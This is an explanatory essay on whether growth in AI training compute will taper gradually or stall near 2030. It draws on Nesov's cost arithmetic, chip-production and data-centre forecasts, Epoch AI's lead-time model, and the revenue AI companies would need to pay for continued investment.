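# Will AI Compute Growth Taper Gradually or Stall Near 2030?

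## What is the argument about 2030, and what does the objection deny?

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in operations per second when they describe a machine. People in the industry also measure it loosely in gigawatts, based on the electric power of the data centres that house the chips. For more than a decade, the compute used for the largest AI models has grown several-fold every year, and the models have improved along with it.

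Growth in AI compute is central to a dispute over when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, will arrive. According to the scaling-window argument, compute is growing exceptionally fast but cannot keep up this pace much past 2030, because money, chips and electricity will run short. On this argument, if AGI does not arrive by about 2030, while growth is fast, it will probably come much later. According to the taper objection, growth will slow gradually to a lower but steady exponential rate. On this view, AI revenue, new chip factories, cheaper computing, new power supply and training across many sites will keep compute growing through the 2030s.

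### Why more compute has made models better

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, describes how developers train these models. In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts missing pieces of text. An automatic check scores each prediction, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have produced a better one. This repeats over trillions of pieces of text. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. With more compute, developers can use more parameters, which capture subtler patterns, and train on more text.

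Researchers track the result with the loss, a measure of prediction error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a roughly similar amount, and scores on many tests rise in similar steps. This regularity, called a "scaling law", is why the dispute concerns growth rates. Each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so a developer who adds the same number of chips every year gains less from each new batch.

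Developers now use the extra operations for more than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Developers also let finished models work on a question for longer, which uses more compute each time the model runs. Todd reports that reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, up from a tiny share in 2024.

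Algorithmic progress lets the same compute produce a more capable model, and effective compute is compute multiplied by those efficiency gains. Todd estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Combined with fourfold growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow twelvefold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates a larger efficiency gain, with developers each year needing about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The scaling-window argument is mainly about physical compute, though its proponents expect algorithmic progress to slow as well.

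### Spending more and paying less

Compute grows because companies spend more on it and because each dollar buys more of it. The computing power a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, is called price-performance. The two factors multiply, so if spending doubles in a year and price-performance rises by 40%, compute grows 2.8-fold.

Todd attributes the growth in training compute to a 2.5-fold yearly rise in spending, a 1.3-fold rise in the processing power of chips and another 1.3-fold rise from adapting those chips to AI work. Together these give a little over fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's separate figures for the leading AI supercomputers show performance doubling every nine months and cost doubling every 13 months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year in performance and 1.9-fold in cost, so performance per dollar grows roughly 1.3-fold. The totals differ, but in both cases spending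 accounts for around two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending also has the more obvious ceiling, because a company cannot double its outlay every year for long unless its income keeps up.

Todd estimates that the compute stock, meaning all AI chips in use at a given time, has grown about threefold a year. Training compute has grown faster because companies have devoted a rising share of their chips to training runs. This additional source of growth cannot last because the share cannot exceed 100%.

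### Nesov's arithmetic

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) worked out what happens to compute growth when spending stops contributing to it. The calculation covers frontier training systems, the largest sets of chips a company can devote to training one model. Costs are for the whole installation, including buildings and networking.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost to build |
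|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
| 2024 | about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | if the trend continues | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | if the trend continues | not given | $770 billion |

The 2022 system trained OpenAI's GPT-4. The 2026 entry is a site at Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI was to use. Speed rises about 160-fold between the two in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

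Nesov then divides the growth in compute between price-performance and spending. An H100 system costs about $45,000 for every 10¹⁵ operations per second. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000, including its share of the installation, but is 2.5 times as fast, so the same speed costs about $22,000. Price-performance therefore improves 1.42-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimated long-run trend of 1.39-fold. The rest of the growth comes from spending, which rises 2.35-fold a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems.

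Two more years at that rate bring the cost to $140 billion, which Nesov considered "still borderline plausible". Another two bring it to $770 billion, which probably nobody would pay unless AI had by then crossed enough capability thresholds to justify it. If spending on the largest system levels off, growth comes only from cheaper computing and drops from 3.55-fold to about 1.4-fold a year. A tenfold increase then takes almost seven years instead of 1.8. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and a second 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until around 2050.

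Later data support the starting rate. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of about 3.3 a year, nearly the same as the growth between Nesov's 2024 and 2026 systems.

The figures describe what the hardware could do, but companies do not always use all of it on one model. Nesov calculated that the 2026 system could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. In December 2026 the LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cited a disclosure by Anthropic that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, a fortieth of that. Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released that year, so the strongest could have used more. The cost arithmetic still holds because it depends on chips and prices, but the size of a training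 system is a weaker guide to the quality of a model than the table might suggest.

The 22-year figure also depends on conditions that Nesov stated. AI must not become a transformative commercial success before the money runs out, and spending on the largest system must stay flat from then on, whereas a commenter who started from chip production instead of budgets expected 1.56-fold growth. Natural text is also running short, so Nesov thought the second 2,000-fold increase would improve pretraining less than the first.

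One reason for pessimism has since weakened. In 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that reinforcement learning usefully scaled beyond modest amounts of training, and thought it might mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already had. By September 2026, Todd reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems designed to stay out of reach. This makes it more likely that AI will have the commercial success that would invalidate Nesov's calculation, although it does not change the price of chips.

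### From compute to the date of AGI

Using slower compute growth to predict when AGI will arrive requires a further step, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied in 2024 in Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*. Aschenbrenner argued that nobody knows how many more orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, so it is most likely to arrive when the world is passing through those orders of magnitude fastest. Aschenbrenner had once thought it a fallacy to single out the present decade, since nobody knows what AGI requires and the probability ought to be spread over many years. That view changed when Aschenbrenner measured the uncertainty in orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years.

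Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute would grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s. Moore's law, the historical trend of improvement in computer chips, added only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its fastest. Much of the difference comes from one-time gains. Spending can rise from a million dollars to hundreds of billions but hardly further, chips that are already fully specialised for AI can't be specialised again, and most of the suitable scientific talent will already be working on AI. Aschenbrenner expected progress after the early 2030s to be "a slow slog".

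Todd's article gives the most recent full statement of the argument, and its ceiling differs from Nesov's. Todd accepts that another hundredfold increase in training compute beyond 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, but thinks AI companies might afford it if their revenue keeps growing at its present rate. Chips are the harder limit. AI already uses about half of the most advanced production capacity, so it cannot keep growing by displacing other products such as phone processors. Growth then depends on new factories and the machines that equip them, and compute might grow by only about 50% a year. Electricity and the supply of researchers also limit growth.

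Todd argues that the outcome depends on whether models can improve enough to pay for their next round of training before it becomes unaffordable, and whether they can take over part of the research before companies run out of people to hire. Todd expects that between 2028 and 2032, either AI will help overcome these bottlenecks and progress will continue or accelerate, or progress will slow. If AI that can contribute to AI research has not appeared by then, the annual probability of its discovery "decreases substantially".

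Todd roughly estimates a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, including decades in which AI remains a useful tool. Todd adds that these figures can shift by 25 percentage points from day to day, so they convey only a general outlook. They still allow a substantial chance of AGI in the early 2030s, which the phrase "by 2030 or much later" leaves out.

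### Three claims inside the objection

People who say that compute growth will taper rather than stall may be making any of three claims. The first is that growth will slow over several years instead of dropping at once. The second is about how fast compute will keep growing after the slowdown. The third, and most ambitious, is that the yearly chance of AGI will not fall after about 2030, contrary to the scaling-window argument.

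The yearly chance of AGI is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If 100 equally likely futures reach the start of 2033 without AGI, and it arrives during 2033 in five of them, the yearly chance for 2033 is 5%. A report on AGI forecasting from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy uses a similar quantity, the probability that the next "trial" produces AGI if every earlier one has failed.

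Growth can slow gradually and still settle at a low rate. A smooth taper might take annual compute growth from threefold in 2030 to 2.5-fold, twofold and 1.7-fold in the next three years, then to Nesov's 1.4-fold from 2034. In that case, compute would grow about 270-fold by the end of 2040. If growth instead dropped abruptly to twofold in 2030 and stayed there, compute would grow about 2,000-fold by the same date. The shape of the slowdown matters a little, since the smooth path would bring Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase forward by five or six years, but over a decade or more the later rate matters far more.

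The yearly chance of AGI can fall even if compute keeps growing quickly. If each further order of magnitude of compute has the same chance of being the one that suffices, the yearly chance depends on how many orders of magnitude growth covers in a year. Growth of 3.55-fold a year covers 0.55 of an order of magnitude and twofold growth covers 0.3, so slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly chance by almost half. Twofold growth is still well above what Nesov or Todd expects under the bottlenecks. Conversely, someone who thinks AGI requires a scientific idea that depends little on compute has no reason to expect the yearly chance to fall in 2030, even if growth drops to 1.4-fold.

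The claim that growth will taper gradually is also the least disputed. Todd writes, "Progress won't suddenly halt", and the article predicts a more gradual slowdown. Showing only that growth will taper therefore doesn't contradict the scaling-window argument in its current form. The dispute is mostly about how fast compute will grow after the slowdown, and whether that rate can keep the yearly chance of AGI from falling.

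## How fast do forecasters expect compute to grow after 2030?

Few people have published growth rates for the 2030s. Most of those who have expect compute to grow 1.25-fold to 1.7-fold a year, compared with threefold or more in recent years. But they measure different things. Some forecast the size of the largest training system one company can build, some the number of chips produced in a year, and others the total electric power of the world's AI data centres.

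### Projecting from budgets and from factories

Nesov's calculation multiplies growth in spending by growth in price-performance. Forecasters can also estimate compute from chip production, by multiplying the computing power of each square millimetre of chip by the total area of AI chips produced in a year. To get the compute for one training run, they multiply the result by the share of those chips that the run uses and by how long it lasts.

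The two methods estimate growth in the same supply of chips, one from what buyers spend and the other from what factories make, so they should give the same growth rate. If buyers plan to buy more chips than factories can make, prices rise and each dollar buys less. If factories can make more chips than buyers planned to buy, prices and profit margins fall. When the two projections disagree, at least one input is probably wrong.

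A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* used the factory method to check Nesov's result. For the following three years, they expected chip efficiency to grow 1.35-fold a year, chip production 1.65-fold, and the share of chips in the largest training run 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's 3.55-fold. The three figures match those in Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

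The commenter expected all three sources of growth to weaken. Chip efficiency would improve somewhat more slowly, and the growth in production and in the share of chips used in one training run came partly from one-time gains. AI chips then took up only 5–10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, so AI could expand into existing capacity. Once AI fills that capacity, production can grow only as fast as the industry adds factories. The share of chips used in one training run also has to stop rising. The commenter's central estimate for the later period was 1.3-fold growth in production and 1.2-fold in chip efficiency, or 1.56-fold in total, compared with Nesov's earlier projection of 1.4-fold.

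The commenter thought profit margins might explain part of the gap. Nesov had implicitly held them fixed, although chip designers would have to cut prices if their customers stopped increasing their spending. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would cut 2.8 years from the 22.5 that a 2,000-fold increase takes at 1.4-fold annual growth, and they could be removed only once.

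Nesov revised the assumption of flat spending. The largest projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion of capital expenditure a year, three to four times as much. Nesov assumed a similar threefold rise from the $140 billion projects of the late 2020s, and assumed that one training system could use two years of a company's capital expenditure, which gave a system costing $840 billion in 2050. Spending would then grow by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase in compute would arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

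The two estimates now nearly matched. Multiplying spending growth of 1.1 by price-performance growth of 1.4 gives 1.54, and multiplying production growth of 1.3 by efficiency growth of 1.2 gives 1.56. The commenter summarized both as growth of about 1.55 times a year from 2028 to 2045.

This agreement is fairly weak evidence for the number. Nesov raised the estimate from 1.4-fold to 1.55-fold based on a comparison with a single bubble, and the commenter said that 1.2-fold growth in both production and efficiency, or 1.44-fold in total, was also very plausible. Nesov also doubted that global chip production was a good guide to what one company would spend. The 1.55-fold figure is an average over 17 years, in which Nesov expected a painful slump in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base. It applies only if AI brings no transformative advance before 2045.

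Todd's article for 80,000 Hours reaches nearly the same total with different factors. It suggests that world chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029, because one company makes the lithography machines that new factories need. Chip efficiency would improve by 30% a year, so compute would again grow 1.56-fold annually. Todd is more pessimistic than the commenter about factories and more optimistic about chip efficiency. Combining the lower estimate of each factor gives 1.44-fold annual growth, and combining the higher ones gives 1.69-fold. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by 38 and the second by 190, so there is a good deal of uncertainty despite the matching totals.

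Dean's forecast supports the upper end of that range. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power of each year's new chips would grow 1.69-fold a year.

### Larger projects take longer

In 2025, Epoch AI proposed a different reason for a slowdown, which is that large projects take a long time. Investors do not know what a thousandfold expansion of compute would earn, and a mistake at that scale would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI therefore expects them to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and see how much revenue the resulting models bring in before deciding on the next step. As projects grow, the lead time between planning a project and deploying the model gets longer because developers run into slower kinds of construction. Investors then wait longer for the results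 that would justify spending more.

| Main constraint | A company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
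| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI used these estimates to derive a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. It then applied the rule to OpenAI, which at the time probably had over $15 billion worth of compute. OpenAI's compute spending had grown roughly 2.2-fold in a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that pace, a single company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times delay it to about 2035. The delays accumulate, so the gap between the projections with and without them widens as the projects grow.

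Epoch AI's figures grow from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, an average of about 1.5-fold a year. Computing power would probably grow faster, because a dollar would buy more computing each year. If price-performance kept improving 1.4-fold a year, computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year on average, above the 1.55-fold estimates. That makes the lead-time model more optimistic than Nesov or Todd about the years to 2035, though it does not predict a steady rate because lead times keep getting longer.

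Epoch AI acknowledged several weaknesses. The rule is rough. One passage puts the added delay at around a year for each tenfold increase, while another implies eight months, or possibly four. Companies can sometimes build much faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies could also apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could spend heavily to shorten the wait. Better benchmarks might let investors predict revenue without waiting for deployment, which would undermine the model's central assumption. Epoch AI also noted that it might have missed bottlenecks that would lengthen the delay, such as the time needed to train enough workers.

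The model applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought companies could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their chips to it. *AI in 2030*, a longer Epoch AI report from the same year, was also more optimistic about the period to 2030. It concluded that compute, investment and energy would probably continue to grow exponentially, and listed investor sentiment and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons they might not.

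OpenAI's plans since then show only a mild slowdown. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast that its data-centre capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Longer lead times have evidently not yet forced OpenAI to slow its spending, but the largest delays in the table begin only at investments of around $300 billion, so spending at this level is a weak test of whether they will.

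### A forecast of the world's AI capacity

The *Compute Forecast* in *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that the global compute stock will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Annual growth has already slowed from 3.4-fold to around 2.2-fold, and the forecast has it falling to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Satellite tracking by the International Energy Agency supports the present rate. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which is growth of at least 2.1-fold a year.

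The figures come largely from the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 forecast 435 gigawatts by 2030. Its 2026 update cut that by almost a third, to 300 gigawatts, according to an earlier version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The Europe 2031 team extended the series to 2031 by fitting a logistic curve, which gave 373 gigawatts.

The growth of about 1.25-fold in the final year comes from a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Growth on such a curve keeps slowing, so 1.25-fold is not a rate at which the forecasters expect growth to settle, and a supporter of the taper objection would be wrong to cite it as the new steady rate. A logistic curve through 30, 300 and 373 gigawatts would level off at roughly 500 gigawatts in the later 2030s, but Europe 2031 used the curve only to add one year and did not argue for any such ceiling.

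These rates also measure growth in electric power, so they leave out improvements in computing per watt. Dean's forecast allows a rough conversion. Dean projected that the power needed for each H100-equivalent, the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, would fall from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 kilowatts in 2027, so computing per watt would improve about 1.24-fold a year. At that rate, today's 2.2-fold growth in gigawatts becomes 2.7-fold growth in computing capacity, not far from Todd's estimate that the compute stock grows threefold a year. Growth of 1.25-fold in gigawatts in 2031 becomes 1.55-fold growth in computing capacity, or stays at 1.25-fold if computing per watt stops improving.

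Todd points out that the AI Futures Project and the lead-time model both predict a gradual slowdown, but the chip-based forecasts rely on much of the same evidence. Todd's figure of 20% growth in chip production draws on remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel and on *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The Europe 2031 team also relies on the AI Futures Project and checks its result against an estimate by Patel. The commenter who debated Nesov used the same growth rates as Dean, who made the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast. If Patel or the AI Futures Project has misjudged how fast chip production can expand, most of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

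Such errors can be large. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, about half of what Europe 2031 estimates for the start of 2026. The two forecasts may differ partly in what they count as an AI data centre, but Dean's may also have been too low within a year.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concludes that shortages of skilled people make it unlikely that manufacturing alone will provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. Growth at today's pace would stay far below that limit. The 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean projected for the end of 2027 could perform about 3 × 10³⁰ operations in a year. If that stock kept tripling every year, as it does at today's pace, the total would reach about 10³⁴ by 2034, a hundredth of the limit. The paper considers a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible.

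### What the growth rates mean over time

Small differences in yearly growth rates lead to large differences in compute over a decade. The table shows how long compute would take to double and to grow a thousandfold at each rate, if that rate stayed constant.

| Yearly growth | What grows | Doubling time | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | Largest training systems, 2022–2026 (*Slowdown After 2028*) | 0.55 years | 5.5 |
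| 3.4-fold | World AI capacity in gigawatts, historical (Europe 2031) | 0.57 years | 5.6 |
| 2.2-fold | World AI capacity in gigawatts, today (Europe 2031) | 0.9 years | 9 |
| 1.69-fold | Computing power of new chips after 2027, from Dean's figures | 1.3 years | 13 |
| 1.55-fold | Compute after the slowdown (Nesov's exchange, and roughly 80,000 Hours) | 1.6 years | 16 |
| 1.4-fold | Largest training systems if spending is flat (*Slowdown After 2028*) | 2.1 years | 21 |
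| 1.25-fold | World AI capacity in gigawatts, 2031 (Europe 2031) | 3.1 years | 31 |

At 1.55-fold growth a year, a gain that recently took five and a half years would take 16. None of these forecasters expects compute growth to stall outright in 2030, so their forecasts support the claim that it will taper. They give less support to the claim that growth will then be steady. Nesov expects a slump, the lead times in Epoch AI's forecast keep lengthening, and the Europe 2031 curve is still flattening when it ends. The 1.55-fold and 1.4-fold rates are steady because the people who calculated them assumed constant inputs.

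### Why the stock keeps growing after output levels off

The compute stock can keep growing even if output, the computing power of the chips produced each year, stops rising. When output has been rising fast, most installed chips are new and few are old enough to retire, so each year's production still adds much more computing power than retirements remove.

Suppose output has grown 2.2-fold a year for a long time and every chip works for five years. If the latest year's output is 100 units, the four previous years produced about 45, 21, 9 and 4. The stock is the sum of all five years' output, about 180. Now suppose output stays flat. Factories make another 100 units the next year while the oldest 4 retire, so the stock rises to about 275, or 1.53-fold. Growth then falls to 1.33-fold, 1.22-fold and 1.12-fold before it stops in the fifth year, when new chips only replace those that retire.

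The same calculation works if output keeps growing, but more slowly. The columns below show how much the stock grows each year after output growth drops from 2.2-fold to a lower rate.

| Year after the change | Output flat | Output grows 1.2-fold | Output grows 1.55-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
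| 5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.55 |

Growth in the stock therefore tapers even when output changes abruptly, which supports the objection in the short run. After five years, though, the stock grows no faster than output. The taper lasts longer when chips stay in use longer. If they lasted eight years, the stock would keep growing for seven years after output became flat, instead of four.

Nesov based a new forecast on this effect in the 2026 post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors.) Nesov now expects two slowdowns. The first comes around 2028, when the industry can no longer raise its yearly output quickly and the present exponential growth ends. The stock keeps growing for several years as chips accumulate. The second, sharper slowdown starts around 2032, as retirements of old chips begin to catch up with production. These dates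 fit the five-year example, in which growth in the stock fades four to five years after output levels off. Nesov nevertheless gave a 50% chance that AI "takeoff" would happen by 2032, before the second slowdown.

A commenter on the post objected that growth would slow but remain exponential. The commenter argued that chipmakers would learn from their current shortage of factory space and build more for 2028 and 2029, that new chips would be faster than the ones they replaced, and that Google's chips or Chinese producers could make up for any failure by Nvidia. Nesov answered that transistors no longer shrink much and that newer manufacturing processes need more time on the scarce lithography machines for each wafer, the silicon disc from which factories cut chips. The computing power produced each year might then grow little faster than the number of machines.

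Forecasters therefore disagree mostly about whether better chips can add to growth when factories expand slowly. If chip production grows 20% a year, as Todd assumes, and efficiency doesn't improve, growth in the stock of compute slows to 1.2-fold a year by the fifth year, as in the middle column of the table. Adding Todd's 30% gain in efficiency makes growth settle near 1.55-fold a year, almost exactly as in the right-hand column.

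## Can revenue from AI keep investment rising?

Forecasts based on chip production assume that somebody will buy the chips. Supporters of the taper objection expect revenue from AI to pay for them. Rising spending accounts for about two-thirds of the recent growth in training compute, so future growth depends heavily on whether AI companies' income can keep up with that spending.

### Revenue so far

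In an article for 80,000 Hours, Todd puts the annualised revenue of the frontier AI companies at around $100 billion in September 2026. This figure, or "run rate", scales up recent sales to a full year. By Todd's count, revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026.

Quarterly revenue has grown similarly. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion over the same year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. The two companies' combined revenue was about 5.5 times what it was a year earlier.

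The newest figures are weaker. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic is still growing, but more slowly than in the spring.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue |
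|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | about $45 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate grew at a pace equivalent to tenfold a year from March to July, then about 2.4-fold a year from July to October. Most of the later increase came in October, and a single month is weak evidence because of how Anthropic calculates the figure. It multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12, so one busy month raises the total quickly. The figures up to May come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the July figure from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the last two from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run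 Rate Jumped* (2026). Ehsan also notes that the company's filing warns of slower growth, possibly much slower.

### Todd's path to $10 trillion

If revenue keeps growing at least threefold a year, as it has for more than four years, it will rise from $100 billion to about $10 trillion in around four years. Todd calculates that it would take two and a half years at the 2026 rate of 5.5-fold. At Anthropic's recent pace of 2.4-fold, the two companies' combined revenue of about $130 billion would reach $10 trillion in five years, near the end of 2031. A one-time drop in the growth rate would therefore delay reaching $10 trillion by only a year or two, but the extrapolation fails if the growth rate keeps falling.

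Todd expects growth to slow if AI stops improving, because customers would run out of tasks worth giving it. Freely available models would also catch up with the best commercial ones and cut into profit margins. But growth could speed up if AI comes closer to fully replacing a worker. Companies could then deploy it more easily, and a small gain in ability would let it do many new tasks. Better algorithms and more chips also reinforce each other, since companies can run more copies of a model while each copy becomes more capable.

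The $10 trillion figure is an order-of-magnitude guess. Todd chose it because $1 trillion seemed too low for a system close to AGI and $100 trillion would be nearly all of world output. $10 trillion is a little under 10% of world output, while white-collar wages are about 25%. Todd notes that AI revenue might be $10 trillion or less even if AI replaced $25 trillion of human labour, since automation would make the work cheaper.

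Todd thinks an AI industry with $10 trillion in revenue would probably be close to AGI already, which creates a difficulty for the taper objection. The scaling-window prediction applies if AGI has not arrived by about 2030, and in that case revenue has most likely fallen well short of Todd's trend. Anyone who expects AI revenue to sustain compute growth through the 2030s therefore needs to estimate how much AI can earn without being able to do most jobs.

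### Who pays for the data centres now

Most of the money for new data centres comes from the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that their capital expenditure had been growing by about 70% a year and that they planned similar growth for 2026. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output, and capital expenditure was consuming most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

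The hyperscalers still have some room to spend more from their own earnings, because their operating profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation on equipment they have already bought and so is lower than the cash they take in. But two more years of 70% growth would almost triple their spending, and unless profits rose nearly as fast, they would need to borrow or sell shares to cover the difference. Epoch AI saw no guarantee that the rapid growth would continue after 2026.

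Some of the hyperscalers' AI income also started out as their own money. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that part of what they invest comes back as cloud revenue, which makes it hard to tell how much demand would exist without the investment. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the rising value of its Anthropic stake. A rise in a stake's value increases reported profit but provides no cash to spend on chips.

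OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its annualised revenue. *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд* (Statsenko, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Investors cover the loss, and were discussing a funding round that would value the company at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI has put off any stock-market listing until 2027.

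Anthropic comes closer to covering its costs with revenue. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of about $4.6 billion, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. By the second quarter of 2026 it was making an operating profit of $974 million, but in the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which currently costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable donations, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.

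That margin would pay for only a small part of the expansion Anthropic has committed to. Its purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The part due by 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, well above the company's present revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Anthropic will reach that level easily if growth stays exponential, but Williams thinks demand for its products might be close to saturation.

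### The revenue a trillion dollars a year would need

A simplified example shows how much AI would have to earn to support spending at roughly today's level. Suppose companies build $1 trillion worth of AI data centres every year, that the equipment lasts five years, and that lenders and shareholders want a 10% annual return. If *C* is the cost of a build, *r* the rate of return and *n* its life in years, the equal yearly payment that returns the money with interest is

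payment = *C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ).

With these numbers, the payment is $264 billion a year for five years. But companies build another trillion dollars' worth each year, so after five years they are paying for five builds at once, a total of $1.32 trillion a year. They also have other costs, such as staff, sales and taxes. If they can spend 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, they need revenue of $2.2 trillion a year.

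The result depends most on that 60%. At 80%, the industry would need $1.6 trillion in revenue, and at 40% it would need $3.3 trillion. Published margins are a poor guide to this figure because they can leave out the cost of training, as Dina (2026) notes of Anthropic's reported 80% margin in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*. The cost of capital matters less. A required return of 6% would lower the total to $2 trillion, and 15% would raise it to $2.5 trillion. Buildings and power equipment last longer than chips, and if 30% of each build lasted 20 years, the industry would need $1.8 trillion at the five-year mark.

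An income of $2.2 trillion is about 17 times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 9% of Todd's $25 trillion for white-collar labour. If the first trillion-dollar build comes in 2027, all five sets of payments fall due in 2032. Just to keep spending flat, revenue would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year until then, much slower than the two companies' combined 5.5-fold growth in the year to September 2026.

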